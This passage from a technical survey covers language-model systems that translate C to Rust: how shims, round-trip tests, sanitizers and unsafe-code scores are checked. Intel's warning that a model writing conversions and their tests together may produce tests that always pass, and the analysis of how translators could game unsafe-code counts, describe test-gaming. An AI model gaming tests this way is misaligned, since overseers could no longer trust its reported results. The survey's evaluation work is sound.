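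In the 2026 version, the model instead writes a short specification alongside each idiomatic function, and an ordinary program generates the shim from it. For the `src` parameter of `bytebuf_append`, the specification could contain this entry:

```json
{ "u_field": { "name": "src", "type": "*const u8",
               "shape": { "ptr": { "kind": "slice", "len_from": "n" } } },
  "i_field": { "name": "src", "type": "&[u8]" } }
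```

`u_field` describes the C-facing parameter and `i_field` the idiomatic one. In this entry, `src` points to an array of length `n`, and the Rust function takes a slice. Other entries can specify whether a pointer may be null or how the fields of two structs correspond. The generator has rules for numbers, strings, arrays, single objects and structs, including rules for writing back a changed struct. Where no rule applies, it leaves a marked gap for the model to fill.

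Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Syzygy*, avoided half of the conversion work. Their tests are written in Rust and call both the C function and its translation, so no C program calls the Rust code and nothing has to go back into C memory. Syzygy proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the C program on test inputs and records the arguments and results of each internal function. It also records array sizes, which pointers are ever null, and which ones overlap.
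2. A language model proposes several translations of a function. Syzygy compiles them with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` and discards those that fail.
3. The model writes a function, `translateArgs`, that converts the C arguments to the types of the Rust function. It can call ready-made conversion functions that look up the recorded sizes and overlaps.
4. The model writes a test that compares the two functions. If the test fails, the model receives the difference and repairs the translation.

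If *x* stands for the C arguments together with the memory they point to, *T* for `translateArgs`, and *f* for the function in each language, the test checks that

*T*(*f*<sub>C</sub>(*x*)) = *f*<sub>Rust</sub>(*T*(*x*)).

For the append example, the left side runs the C function and converts the resulting "hi!" to Rust. The right side converts "hi" and "!" to Rust and then calls the Rust `append`.

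Shetty and colleagues translated Zopfli, a compression library with about 3,000 lines and 98 functions, in about 15 hours for about $2,500. They knew of no larger tested translation into safe Rust at the time. They wrote the Rust structs by hand, because a poor choice of field types would have affected every function that used them. The translation used 26 test inputs. When they later compressed a million random strings, some runs crashed, and they traced the crashes to a single function. After the model repaired that function, the whole suite passed. The suite compared compression ratios, which is a weaker check than comparing the compressed bytes.

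Without the function tests, the same system produced a version of Zopfli for under $100. It compiled, but crashed on the input "Hello, World".

Intel's IDEAS produces shims that C programs can also use outside the tests. According to its repository, each library has three crates: the safe translation, the C-compatible wrappers (Intel's term for shims), and the C code that IDEAS has not yet replaced. The compiler rejects unsafe code in the translation crate. IDEAS generates each wrapper's signature with bindgen, a tool that produces Rust declarations from C headers, and lets the model write only the body. It discards a response if the signature differs from bindgen's by even one byte. This prevents the mistake that made C2SaferRust fail TRACTOR's library cases.

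IDEAS then replaces the C function with the wrapper and runs the tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, it translates the function again from scratch. Intel considers unsafe code in the wrappers acceptable only until the calling code is also in Rust.

| | SACTOR | Syzygy | IDEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the conversions | rules applied to a specification from the model; the model fills gaps | the model, using ready-made functions | bindgen writes the signature, the model writes the body |
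| Direction of the calls | C program calls Rust | Rust test calls C and Rust | C program calls Rust |
| Place for unsafe code | first-step translation, shims | argument conversion, tests | wrappers, type conversion |
| Safety of the core | the prompt asks for it | the compiler enforces it | the compiler enforces it |

Intel compared translations made with and without test results as feedback, using 80 projects from TRACTOR's second battery. With feedback, the number of projects that passed all their tests rose from 63 to 70 for GPT-5.4 and from 73 to 75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests cover only defined behaviour.

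Intel also translated a command-line program based on libgit2 without running any tests during translation. The roughly 116,000 lines of Rust were all safe and compiled, but `git blame` crashed immediately, and several file functions were only stubs. A developer using a coding agent needed about eight hours to make the official benchmark script run without crashing and `git blame` produce the right output on one repository.

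### How often the shim is at fault

If a C test fails, the error may be in the core, in the shim or in the test. SACTOR's results give some idea of how often the shim is responsible. Zhou and colleagues first used 200 small programs, half from TransCoder-IR, a collection of solutions to coding exercises, and half from Project CodeNet, which contains submissions to programming contest sites. The table shows how many of each hundred passed their tests after each step:

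| Model | TransCoder-IR, first step | TransCoder-IR, idiomatic | CodeNet, first step | CodeNet, idiomatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 93 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 80 | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 78 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 64 | 83 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 54 | 86 | 83 |

Most models lost only a few programs in the idiomatic step, which uses the shims, but the losses were much larger on real projects. With GPT-4o, SACTOR translated 788 of 966 functions from 50 CRUST-Bench projects in the first step and completed 32 projects. In the idiomatic step, it translated 249 of the 580 functions in those 32 projects and completed only eight. These figures are not comparable with the CRUST-Bench results given earlier, because Zhou and colleagues used the projects' C tests and let the model choose the Rust interfaces.

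They name a main cause for each project that failed. For the 24 projects that completed the first step but not the idiomatic one, the causes add up as follows:

| Main cause | Projects |
|---|---|
| The shim compiled but failed when it ran | 8 |
| The shim did not compile | 6 |
| The idiomatic code did not compile, or its names did not match | 5 |
| The idiomatic code failed when it ran | 4 |
| A C type was missing | 1 |

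In 14 of the 24 projects, the main problem was the shim. In `bitset`, the shim treated a number of bits as a number of bytes and read past the end of the array. In `libbase122`, it lost the reader's position between calls. Three projects failed because of problems with open files. A Rust `File` closes its file when it goes out of scope, so a shim that wraps a C program's open file in a `File` can close it while the C program still needs it. In two other projects, the shim did not compile because SACTOR's logging code could not print one of the types, a problem unrelated to the translation or the conversion.

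The models above all date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better specifications and fill the gaps more reliably. On libogg, a multimedia library with 77 functions, the first step succeeded for every function. The idiomatic step succeeded for 41 functions with GPT-4o and 60 with GPT-5. Ten of GPT-5's 17 failures were functions that called another failed function. Of the other seven, three failed their tests, three had no shim that compiled, and one was a function that did not compile. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that shims remain a problem even as the model makes fewer mistakes in the Rust code.

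A failure in the shim can also originate in the core. SACTOR gives the model Crown's analysis of which C pointers refer to arrays and which own their memory. Without that analysis, GPT-4o's count for libogg fell from 41 functions to 34. In one case, the model translated a struct's pointer to a byte buffer as a plain number. No shim could recover the bytes from that number, so the Rust type had to change.

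### When a shim masks a fault in the core

A shim can also make a wrong translation pass. Suppose the core's `take` returns the bytes but forgets to empty the buffer:

```rust
pub fn take(&mut self) -> Vec<u8> {
    self.bytes.clone()
}
```

The shim for `bytebuf_take` might end like this:

```rust
let bytes = buf.take();
// ... copy `bytes` into memory from malloc, release the old block ...
unsafe { b.write(CByteBuf { data: ptr::null_mut(), len: 0, cap: 0 }) };
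```

The C test passes because it gets the right bytes and an empty buffer. However, the shim rather than the core emptied the buffer, and the shim then discarded `buf` with the old bytes still in it. A Rust program that calls `take` twice would get the same bytes twice. For the C test to expose the error, the shim would have to write back whatever `buf` contains after the call. The Rust test shown earlier also exposes the error, because it calls `take` a second time on the same object.

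Conversions that lose information have a similar effect. An example shim in SACTOR's prompts turns a null string pointer into an empty string, so the core cannot distinguish the two even if the C function does. The same example replaces invalid UTF-8 bytes with a substitute character, so the core may receive different text than the C function would.

In Syzygy's comparison, `translateArgs` converts both the inputs and the expected results, so anything it drops is missing from both. If it always returned empty buffers, the test for `append` would compare two empty buffers, and a core that did nothing would pass. Syzygy discards versions of `translateArgs` that fail to run, but this one would run. Tests of the whole library offer some protection because they do not depend on the conversion for each internal function.

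A tester can look for shims that bypass the core by breaking the core on purpose. If the C tests still pass after the tester empties the body of the core's `append`, either no test exercises the function or the shim does the appending itself.

### Testing the conversions separately

A round-trip test converts a value to the other language and back, and compares the result with the original. It needs no translated functions, so a failure cannot come from their logic. IDEAS generates such tests for data structures before it translates the functions that use them. One of Intel's examples is a linked list whose blocks each hold eight bytes and a pointer to the next block. The conversion to Rust copies the list into nested `Box` values, and the conversion back allocates new C structs. The test builds a list of two blocks, converts it to Rust and back, and checks the bytes in both blocks and the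 null pointer at the end.

SACTOR also converts test values back and forth, but it starts from a C value, converts it to Rust, back to C, and to Rust again, then compares the two Rust values. If a conversion to Rust copied only the first 16 bytes of a 32-byte key, both Rust values would contain the same 16 bytes and match. IDEAS would find the error because it would compare the original 32 bytes with the 16 returned. SACTOR's specification can also exclude fields from the comparison, for example if they point to memory that another part of the program owns.

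Neither comparison detects errors that cancel out. If one conversion reverses the bytes and the other reverses them again, the round trip succeeds, but the core works on reversed data. The conversions could even pass without converting anything, if one stores the address of the C struct in the Rust value and the other returns it. Intel warns that because the model writes the Rust type, the conversions and their tests in a single response, it may produce conversions that do nothing useful or tests that always pass. A better test would also check a few Rust values directly, for example that the C bytes "hi" become a `ByteBuf` that returns "hi".

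*Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses round trips to decide which code to regenerate. Its system translates Go to Rust, where values also need conversion before a test can compare the two versions. The system tests the conversions first. If a round trip fails, it generates new conversions and leaves the translation unchanged. After a fixed number of failures, it translates the types again, on the assumption that they are at fault.

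Once the round trips succeed, the system compares the outputs of the original and translated functions. If they differ, it keeps the types, signatures and conversions fixed and regenerates only the function body. This prevents the model from making a test pass by changing the conversion. However, if a faulty conversion passes the round-trip test, the system will keep rewriting a function that may already be correct. IDEAS and SACTOR could use the same procedure, since it does not depend on Go.

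### Sanitizers and Miri

Comparing outputs does not reliably reveal memory errors in a shim. The shim in `bitset` read past the end of an array, an error that can go unnoticed if the neighbouring memory is readable. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) combine output comparisons with tools that detect such errors. Two of these researchers also wrote Intel's post on IDEAS.

Crustify solves the reverse problem by leaving the library in C and generating a safe Rust interface for it, so that Rust programs can call the C code without containing unsafe code themselves. Language model agents write these bindings, along with tests that call each C function both directly and through its binding. Other agents review the results. People also make mistakes in this kind of code. Momeu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust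 libraries that call foreign functions.

Sanitizers add checks to a program during compilation and report errors while it runs. Miri interprets Rust code instead and checks each step against the language's rules. Momeu and colleagues describe the following tools, and use all of them except MemorySanitizer:

| Tool | Detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | use of memory outside an allocation or after its release | does not check Rust's aliasing rules |
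| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | operations that C leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow | does not check Rust's aliasing rules |
| ThreadSanitizer | data races | does not check Rust's aliasing rules |
| MemorySanitizer | reads of uninitialised memory | requires checks in the whole program, including all libraries |
| Miri | undefined behaviour in Rust, including broken aliasing rules | does not check C code, and is orders of magnitude slower |
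| BorrowSanitizer | broken aliasing rules, including those that C code breaks | still under development |

The aliasing rules are the limits on overlapping references and pointers described earlier. All of these tools check only the code that a test runs, so Crustify's agents also measure which lines of Rust and C their tests reach. For libgit2 and the media library ffmpeg, Crustify wrapped about 42% of the public interface. The tests reached about 99% of the Rust code for both, but only 46% of the C code in libgit2 and 67% in libavutil, the one part of ffmpeg wrapped so far. The reviewing agents fixed 8 defects for libgit2 and 13 for ffmpeg through which a Rust program could have caused undefined behaviour.

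Most of these checks also work on shims for a translated library. A tester can compile the C tests and the Rust library with AddressSanitizer, which would report an access past the end of an array like the one in `bitset`. Miri can't interpret a C test program, so to use it the tester has to write Rust tests that call the exported functions with raw pointers. Such a test could reveal, for example, that a shim turns two overlapping C pointers into two `&mut` references.

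When a comparison in Crustify fails, the fault is normally in the binding or the test, because the direct call and the call through the binding run the same C code. In a translation, the fault could also be in the core's logic. A developer could rule that out by temporarily wrapping the original C functions in the core's Rust interface and running the C tests through the shims. Any new failure would then come from the conversions.

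Crustify's reviewers also accept a report of undefined behaviour or different results only if they can reproduce it through the Rust interface. The corresponding test for a translated library calls the safe core directly, with the failed C test's inputs written as Rust values. If the core also gives the wrong answer, its logic needs repair. If it gives the right answer, the fault is probably in the shim, although the core's types may lack something the C program needs, as in the libogg struct that stored a number instead of its buffer.

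## Can a translation keep the C interface first and replace it later?

A translator can also change the interface last. It starts with Rust functions with C signatures, makes the code inside them safe one function at a time, and gives a function its Rust signature only once its callers can use it. Until then, the library stays callable from C, so the original tests can check every step.

Keeping the C interface at first avoids having to change many functions at once. Suppose twenty functions call `count_lines_c`, the earlier version that takes a `*const CByteBuf`. If a translator changes the parameter to `&[u8]`, none of the callers compile until they pass a slice. Many of them only have a raw pointer to pass, because their own callers gave them one. The change therefore spreads up through the program, and nobody can run a test until it is complete.

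The automated systems described below start from C2Rust output, which already compiles and behaves like the C program. According to the C2Rust documentation, the translated files export and import functions through the C API instead of using each other as ordinary Rust modules. Each other file that calls `count_lines_c` therefore has its own declaration of the signature, which the compiler does not check against the definition. If a translator changes only the definition, the program may still compile but pass the wrong arguments. C2Rust's `--reorganize-definitions` option replaces these declarations with direct imports.

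### Changing a function together with its callers

C2SaferRust, the system whose libraries did not link against TRACTOR's harness, changes a function's signature and all its uses in one step. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with `gettext_quote`, a function in GNU's `cat` that looks up the right quotation mark for the user's language and is called in two places. The prompt contains the function, both calls and the file's imports. The language model returns a new function and a new version of each call. C2SaferRust inserts all three, compiles the program and runs the tests. If something fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times. If every attempt fails, the system restores the original code.

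C2SaferRust translates each function before its callers, so that the callers can use the new types. It splits functions longer than 150 lines into pieces. Only the piece with the signature can affect other functions, because the model must not change the variables that enter or leave any other piece.

With GPT-4o mini, a small model, C2SaferRust reduced the unsafe lines in seven GNU command-line programs by 24% on average, for less than a dollar per program. A variant that translated directly from C, without the C2Rust code in the prompt, achieved about 17%. The number of calls inside unsafe code fell by only 8%, partly because the model's code still called C functions. In `simple_cat`, for example, the model merged a pointer and a length into the slice `&mut [u8]`, but the new function turns the slice back into a pointer to pass it to `safe_read`. C2SaferRust also leaves struct definitions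 unchanged, so functions that use them still have to handle raw pointers.

The prompt grows with the number of callers, and a mistake in any rewritten call makes the whole attempt fail. *ENCRUST* describes this coordination between callers as the main obstacle to using the method on larger projects.

### One function with two signatures

*ENCRUST* avoids the coordination by temporarily giving each function both a C signature and a Rust one. A shim keeps the C signature for the old callers, and a second function uses Rust types and contains the logic. SACTOR's idiomatic step also uses shims, but ENCRUST puts them between functions inside the Rust program as well and later removes most of them.

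The system works through the call graph from callees to callers. If functions call each other in a circle, it orders them by name. For `gettext_quote`, the code changes as follows (simplified):

```rust
// C2Rust output
unsafe extern "C" fn gettext_quote(
    msgid: *const c_char, s: quoting_style,
) -> *const c_char { /* logic with raw pointers */ }

// ENCRUST's replacement: a safe function and a shim
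fn gettext_quote_safe(msgid: &CStr, s: quoting_style) -> *const c_char {
    /* logic with Rust types */
}

unsafe extern "C" fn gettext_quote(
    msgid: *const c_char, s: quoting_style,
) -> *const c_char {
    let msgid = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(msgid) };
    gettext_quote_safe(msgid, s)
}

// A caller, which stays the same
right_quote = gettext_quote(c"'".as_ptr(), style);
```

The shim contains only conversions and one call. `gettext_quote_safe` no longer needs `unsafe` in its signature, but it still returns a raw pointer that its callers have to handle.

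GPT-4o writes the pair from the C source, the C2Rust version, the Rust signatures of functions that ENCRUST has already translated, and the available struct types. The prompt leaves out the callers, which keeps it short. ENCRUST then inserts the pair into the complete program, compiles it and runs all the tests. The model has five attempts. If none succeeds, ENCRUST restores the unsafe original from a copy of the file, so the program works after every step.

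Without the callers, however, the model has to choose the Rust types from local information. Chen and colleagues' tool instead analyses the whole program first to choose the types, so a translator can then write the function bodies one at a time and rely on them fitting together. ENCRUST can start without this analysis, but a caller may have to convert or copy data if the types chosen earlier do not suit it.

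### Paired structs and the rule against taking ownership

Functions also share structs, and changing a field would break all the code that uses it. ENCRUST therefore keeps each C struct and adds a Rust counterpart for those that contain raw pointers. In the counterpart, an array with a length becomes a `Vec`, a string becomes an `Option<CString>`, and a nullable pointer to a single value becomes an `Option<Box<T>>`. Structs without pointers can stay the same, as can system types such as `FILE`, whose layout the operating system or the C library determines.

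For `CByteBuf`, the counterpart would hold a `Vec<u8>`. One conversion creates it from the C struct, and another produces a C struct whose `data` points into the `Vec`. The first conversion must follow a strict rule, which *ENCRUST* calls "Copy, Never Own". These two lines show the difference:

```rust
// allowed: copies the bytes into new memory
let bytes = unsafe { slice::from_raw_parts(c.data, c.len) }.to_vec();

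// forbidden: takes over the existing memory
let bytes = unsafe { Vec::from_raw_parts(c.data, c.len, c.cap) };
```

In the forbidden version, the `Vec` frees the C memory when the safe function returns. An untranslated caller still has the old `CByteBuf` and would read freed memory through it. A string field may also point to a literal in the program file, which no code may free. ENCRUST's prompt includes the rule and some counterexamples, but only the tests can catch a violation.

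Copying causes problems when a function changes its arguments. The shim for `bytebuf_append` shown earlier writes the result back to the C struct, but a shim that consists only of conversions and one call has no step for this, so the model would have to keep the C struct in the inner function. Converting back to C is also risky. If safe code passed the resulting temporary `CByteBuf` to the untranslated `bytebuf_append`, `realloc` might receive memory that belongs to a Rust `Vec`.

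### Removing the shims

After translating all the functions, ENCRUST tries to remove each shim. It takes the conversion from the shim, inserts it wherever the program calls the function, deletes the shim and gives its name to the safe function:

```rust
pub fn gettext_quote(msgid: &CStr, s: quoting_style) -> *const c_char {
    /* logic with Rust types */
}

right_quote = gettext_quote(
    unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(c"'".as_ptr()) }, style,
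);
```

This step follows fixed rules and does not use a language model. Some rules simplify the call. If the argument already has the right Rust type, the conversion is unnecessary. A null pointer can become `None`, and a pointer followed by a length can become a slice. The rules miss some simplifications, though. In the code above, a developer would pass `c"'"` directly, since it is already a `&CStr`.

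ENCRUST compiles and tests the program after removing each shim and restores the shim if anything fails. It removed the shims for 1,210 of 1,514 pairs.

Changing a function's signature can introduce an error that both the compiler and the tests miss. C programs often pass a function's address to other code, such as `atexit`, which calls the function when the program ends. If the Rust code stores the address with its full type, changing the signature causes a compiler error. But a cast such as `gettext_quote as *const ()` discards the type, so it still compiles after the change. Code that later calls this address passes one C pointer, while the new function expects a `&CStr`, which consists of an address and a length. The result is undefined behaviour, which a test reveals only if it makes that call.

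ENCRUST therefore searches for such casts and leaves the affected shims alone. In a second phase, a language model agent examines each cast. If C code needs the address, the agent keeps a small shim with the C signature. Otherwise it can rewrite the cast and remove the shim.

The agent also works on problems that involve several files, such as structs and functions that the first phase failed to translate. For global variables, it chooses the simplest safe type that fits. A value that never changes becomes a constant, a changing number becomes an atomic, and more complex data goes into a `Mutex`, a lock that gives one thread access at a time. Variables used in signal handlers cannot go into a `Mutex`, because the handler may interrupt the code that holds the lock. The agent completed 790 of 1,133 tasks, including 227 of 363 global variables.

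### How much unsafe code remains

*ENCRUST* covers the same seven GNU programs as C2SaferRust and eight libraries. The table adds up the counts for all 15:

| Measure | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | ENCRUST, first phase | ENCRUST, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe lines | 138,169 | 106,159 | 96,433 | 85,914 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | 4,563 | 3,405 | 3,155 | 2,910 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 17,648 | 12,296 | 9,863 | 6,218 |
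| Unsafe type casts | 78,299 | 57,327 | 47,334 | 40,667 |
| Calls in unsafe code | 25,627 | 22,452 | 23,454 | 21,818 |

ENCRUST removed 38% of the unsafe lines and 65% of the dereferences, and every program still passed all its tests. Of the unsafe lines that remain, 43% are in one program, `optipng`. The agent does not go back to functions whose shims the first phase removed, even if their bodies still contain unsafe code.

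Calls in unsafe code fell the least. In the seven GNU programs, they went from 10,414 to 9,336, and in `cat` and `truncate` they increased. ENCRUST attributes this to the remaining shims, each of which is an unsafe function to call. The final version of `gettext_quote` shows another cause. Its caller no longer makes an unsafe call to the function, but makes one to `CStr::from_ptr` instead. The unsafe operation has moved from the shim to the caller, so a shim with ten callers may leave ten such operations. They disappear only once the callers have suitable Rust values to pass.

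The comparison with C2SaferRust may favour ENCRUST. *ENCRUST* reports that both systems ran with GPT-4o, but its C2SaferRust counts for all seven GNU programs are identical to those Nitin and colleagues published for GPT-4o mini. If these are the earlier results, part of ENCRUST's advantage on these programs may come from the stronger model.

The tests also reach only a minority of the functions:

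| Programs | Functions | Functions that the tests run |
|---|---|---|
| Seven GNU programs | 1,210 | 314 (26%) |
| Eight libraries | 1,156 | 631 (55%) |
| Total | 2,366 | 945 (40%) |

For the other 60%, a translation only has to compile, so the tests would miss a violation of the copying rule in one of these functions. C2SaferRust's results suggest that the lack of tests also affects the figures for unsafe code. It reduced unsafe lines by an average of 24% over all functions but 14% over those that the tests run. One likely reason is that no test can reject a bad translation of an untested function, though the tested functions may also be harder to translate.

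### Replacing a program piece by piece

Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, uses the name "Ship of Theseus" for a staged translation of iodine, after the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Iodine is a program of about 12,500 lines that sends internet traffic inside queries to DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name. The translation again began with C2Rust output, and a language model agent then rewrote the functions, working from callees to callers. Sartakov chose the order of the larger steps and handled problems that concerned the whole program.

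Five criteria determine when the Rust code counts as idiomatic:

| | Criterion | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | no `unsafe` in function signatures | an unsafe block in the body, where necessary |
| C2 | buffers as slices | `*const c_char` becomes `&[u8]` |
| C3 | no `static mut` | atomics for numbers, `Mutex` for other data |
| C4 | `extern "C"` only where C code calls the function | internal functions use Rust's own calling convention |
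| C5 | no C string or memory functions | Rust methods replace `strlen`, `memcpy` and `malloc` |

C1 concerns only the signature, so a function can meet it and still be unsound, like `first_byte` in the first section.

Each new piece must pass two gates. Gate A requires that the program compile and that the new code meet the criteria that apply at that point. Gate B requires the tunnel to carry real traffic through a public DNS server for at least 30 seconds, including a file download and a network speed test, and to pass a test of its message format. If the piece fails Gate B, the system adds logging to the old and new code, runs both on the same inputs, and gives the first differences to the model.

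The agent changed signatures and function bodies first (C1, C2, C4 and C5) and global variables afterwards (C3). Several obstacles had more to do with C2Rust's output and the remaining C interface than with the logic of iodine:

- C2Rust translates each file separately, so the struct `sockaddr_storage` appeared as six incompatible Rust types. Sartakov had to merge such duplicates before the functions that use them could call each other directly.
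- iodine stores the functions that encode its data as C function pointers in a struct. The new safe encoders did not fit these pointers, so each one needed a temporary shim. A Rust `enum` later replaced four duplicated structs and eight shims in a single step.
- Putting three global variables behind locks at the same time produced a program that compiled and connected but transferred no data, because parts of it waited for each other forever. Changing one variable at a time exposed the cause.
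- The C function `getopt`, which reads command-line options, returns results in global variables that belong to the C library. No Rust type can make access to them safe. Sartakov left them in place and recommends replacing `getopt` itself.

The result has about 10,300 lines of Rust. The work covered 168 functions and 37 global variables and took 37 hours over four days. Sartakov measures progress with two counts. `unsafe extern "C"` declarations and `no_mangle` attributes fell by 95%, which mainly shows how much of the C interface is gone. Pointer arithmetic and similar low-level operations fell by 57%, from 463 to 198, which is closer to a measure of safety. The remaining operations are mostly where the program exchanges data with C code or the operating system.

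Gate B found several errors that the compiler had accepted, including a missing zero byte at the end of a string and timeouts for host names that are not valid UTF-8. But 30 seconds of normal traffic contains few malformed messages, so the test can miss errors in how the program handles them. For example, in a simplified listing of the function that reads DNS names, the C version treats a length byte of 100 as a reference to another part of the message, while the Rust version copies the next 100 bytes as text. This difference may exist only in the listing, but ordinary traffic would not reveal it in the program either, because DNS limits these lengths to 63. The study also covered only one program and had no comparison method, so its results don't establish how well the approach works elsewhere.

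### What happens to the C tests

A C test needs the function's exported symbol, the C calling convention and matching types. The effect on the test depends on which of these the translator changes:

| Change | Effect on a C test |
|---|---|
| remove `no_mangle` | the test cannot find the function, and linking or loading fails |
| remove `extern "C"` but keep `no_mangle` | the test finds the function, but the two may disagree about where the arguments are |
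| replace `*mut T` with `&mut T` | the test still works if its pointers are valid and do not overlap |
| replace `*const c_char` with `&CStr` | the test finds the function but passes no length |

A missing symbol is the least harmful outcome, since the tester notices it immediately. If the C caller doesn't pass a length that the Rust function expects, the function reads whatever value is in the register, and the test may crash, fail or even pass. *ENCRUST* can cause this mismatch. When its agent translates a function in the second phase, it keeps an existing `extern "C"` and `no_mangle` but replaces `*const c_char` with `&CStr`, which includes a length.

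The systems in this section avoid the problem by testing complete programs. C2SaferRust runs Bash and Perl scripts on the finished executable. Some of its benchmark libraries come with C unit tests, but Nitin and colleagues did not use them because, they said, C unit tests cannot run on Rust programs. TRACTOR's harness shows that they can if the Rust functions keep their C signatures, which C2SaferRust does not ensure.

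ENCRUST uses the same scripts for the GNU programs. For the eight libraries, it compares a driver program's output with the C version's. Once the exports have Rust signatures, the driver must either be in Rust too or call functions that still have a shim. Sartakov tests through network traffic, which does not depend on any function signature. Reboot's tests do not need a C interface either, because Wang and colleagues made every stage a complete program.

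None of these methods gives existing C programs a library they can link against. For that, the translation has to keep shims for the functions in the header while all the internal functions change to Rust signatures. The developers of librsvg, a library that draws SVG images, did this by hand. According to *Exposing C and Rust APIs*, they translated the internal code first and linked it into the existing C library. The public C functions were relatively easy to translate after that, because everything beneath them was already in Rust. The developers then added a public Rust interface, initially to move the test suite to Rust and run the tests in parallel.

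librsvg kept its C interface. In August 2019, Mena Quintero moved it into a separate crate (*Move C API glue to a librsvg_c_api crate*, 2019). This crate and the one with the Rust interface both depend on a third, which contains the internal code. According to the documentation in librsvg's source code, the public structs still have the layout C programs expect, while the actual data is in a separate Rust type.

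| Translation | Tests | C interface at the end |
|---|---|---|
| C2SaferRust | scripts that run the executable | lost wherever a signature changed |
| ENCRUST | scripts; driver programs for libraries | only where a shim remains |
| iodine | network traffic and a message-format test | only callbacks and entry points |
| librsvg | Rust test suite | complete, in its own crate |

ENCRUST's method could produce a library like librsvg if it removed only the shims between internal functions. The C-ABI harness would then work from the first C2Rust version to the final one. The owner could also write Rust tests and run them alongside the C tests on the same build.

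## How should a score treat unsafe code that its own tests require?

A score that rewards passing C-ABI tests but deducts points for unsafe code penalises some code that the tests require. The tests pass raw pointers to exported functions, many of which cannot use them without unsafe operations. How much this distorts the score depends on which unsafe operations it counts.

### Three counting rules for an invented library

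Suppose a C library has 12 public functions with equally many tests each, and that its signatures force a Rust translation to use 20 unsafe operations in the exports. Two translations pass every test. One has a core without unsafe code, and the other has 45 more unsafe operations in its core. All these numbers are invented, as is the formula for the score:

score = *p* − 0.01 × *u*

Here *p* is the share of tests passed and *u* is the number of unsafe operations that count. An evaluator could define *u* in three ways:

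- **Raw count:** every unsafe operation in the library counts.
- **Reference count:** the evaluator writes a reference set of shims, which contains 20 unsafe operations, and counts only what a translation has beyond 20. The result cannot be negative.
- **Safe-core rule:** the core must compile under `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, or the score is 0. Operations in the shims do not count.

The last three rows of the table show how a translator could exploit these rules:

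| Translation | Tests passed | Unsafe operations, exports + core | Raw count | Reference count | Safe-core rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 12/12 | 20 + 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe core | 12/12 | 20 + 45 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Safe core, one function missing | 11/12 | 11 + 0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Unsafe core with unsound helpers | 12/12 | 20 + 4 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0 |
| All logic in the exports | 12/12 | 65 + 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

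The raw count ranks the safe core above the unsafe one, but it also lets a translator score higher by leaving a function out. In the third row, one export would need nine of the 20 operations, so the translator makes it return an error code without touching its pointers. The translation loses 0.083 for failing a twelfth of the tests but avoids a penalty of 0.09 for the nine operations.

The reference count removes that incentive because *u* stops at zero. However, the translation with the missing function could now use nine unsafe operations in its core without losing points. A separate allowance for each function would prevent this. The result also depends on how the evaluator writes the reference. The direct export of `bytebuf_append` shown earlier has four unsafe operations, and the shim for the same function has seven. If the reference consists of direct exports, a translator that puts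 shims over a safe core loses points.

Both counts miss unsound helper functions. Suppose the 45 operations in the unsafe core all read or write single bytes. The translator can replace them with calls to two functions, one of which is:

```rust
fn read_at(p: *const u8, i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *p.add(i) }
}
```

This function contains two unsafe operations, and a matching `write_at` contains two more. Calling either function is not an unsafe operation, because neither is marked `unsafe`. The core's count of unsafe operations therefore falls from 45 to 4, although the program behaves as before. Clippy's check for such functions covers only public ones, so it would not report these two.

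The safe-core rule rejects the helpers along with the rest of the unsafe core. It has to cover the core's dependencies too, since `forbid` applies to one crate and a translator could move the helpers to another. The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't count the exports, where the translator in the last row of the table has put all the logic. Counting the shims' unsafe operations beyond the reference would reduce that row's score to 0.55. But no count of unsafe operations can detect a shim that turns its pointer into a slice, within the allowance, and then does all the work in safe code without calling the core.

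### Comparing libraries with executables

If the library's safe core were part of a command-line program, its tests would not need C exports, and the core would score 1.00 under the raw count instead of 0.80. An executable with 15 avoidable unsafe operations would score 0.85, which is better than the library's score even though none of the library's unsafe operations are avoidable.

A translator's total therefore depends partly on the mix of libraries and executables it is tested on. According to Intel, 68 of the 80 projects in TRACTOR's second battery are libraries. If each library needed 20 unsafe operations, a translator that wrote only safe cores would still have 1,360 unsafe operations on this battery, but none on a battery of 80 executables. So averages for libraries and executables should stay separate, as should averages for translators that attempted different cases.

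Some papers report the share of translations that contain any unsafe code, which Luo and colleagues call the unsafe rate. This measure is reasonable for executables, but it would usually count a library with pointer arguments as unsafe whether or not its core is safe. If it also counted the export attribute as unsafe code, every library tested through its C symbols would count as unsafe, even one that only adds numbers.

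For executables, an evaluator can forbid unsafe code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for C to Rust Translation* for 63 command-line programs averaging 473 lines. In their system, ACToR (unrelated to Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR), one agent translates while another looks for inputs on which the C and Rust programs differ. The code must be safe after every round, and the final translations still passed more than 90% of the tests on average. But forbidding unsafe code throughout a library would reject every translation that a C-ABI harness can call.

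### What TRACTOR counts and publishes

Okhravi and colleagues count operations that need an unsafe context rather than the code inside unsafe blocks. Their modified compiler lists calls to unsafe functions, inline assembly, uses of mutable global variables, raw-pointer dereferences and several other operations. `bytebuf_append` has four such operations whether each one has its own unsafe block or a single block covers the whole body, but a count of unsafe lines would differ greatly between the two versions.

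The tool cannot separate required operations from avoidable ones, or shims from exports that contain program logic. Some unsafe code may be justified even in executables. Okhravi and colleagues therefore publish the raw numbers and describe the kind of unsafe code in each translation. They also do not combine correctness, safety, performance and style into one score.

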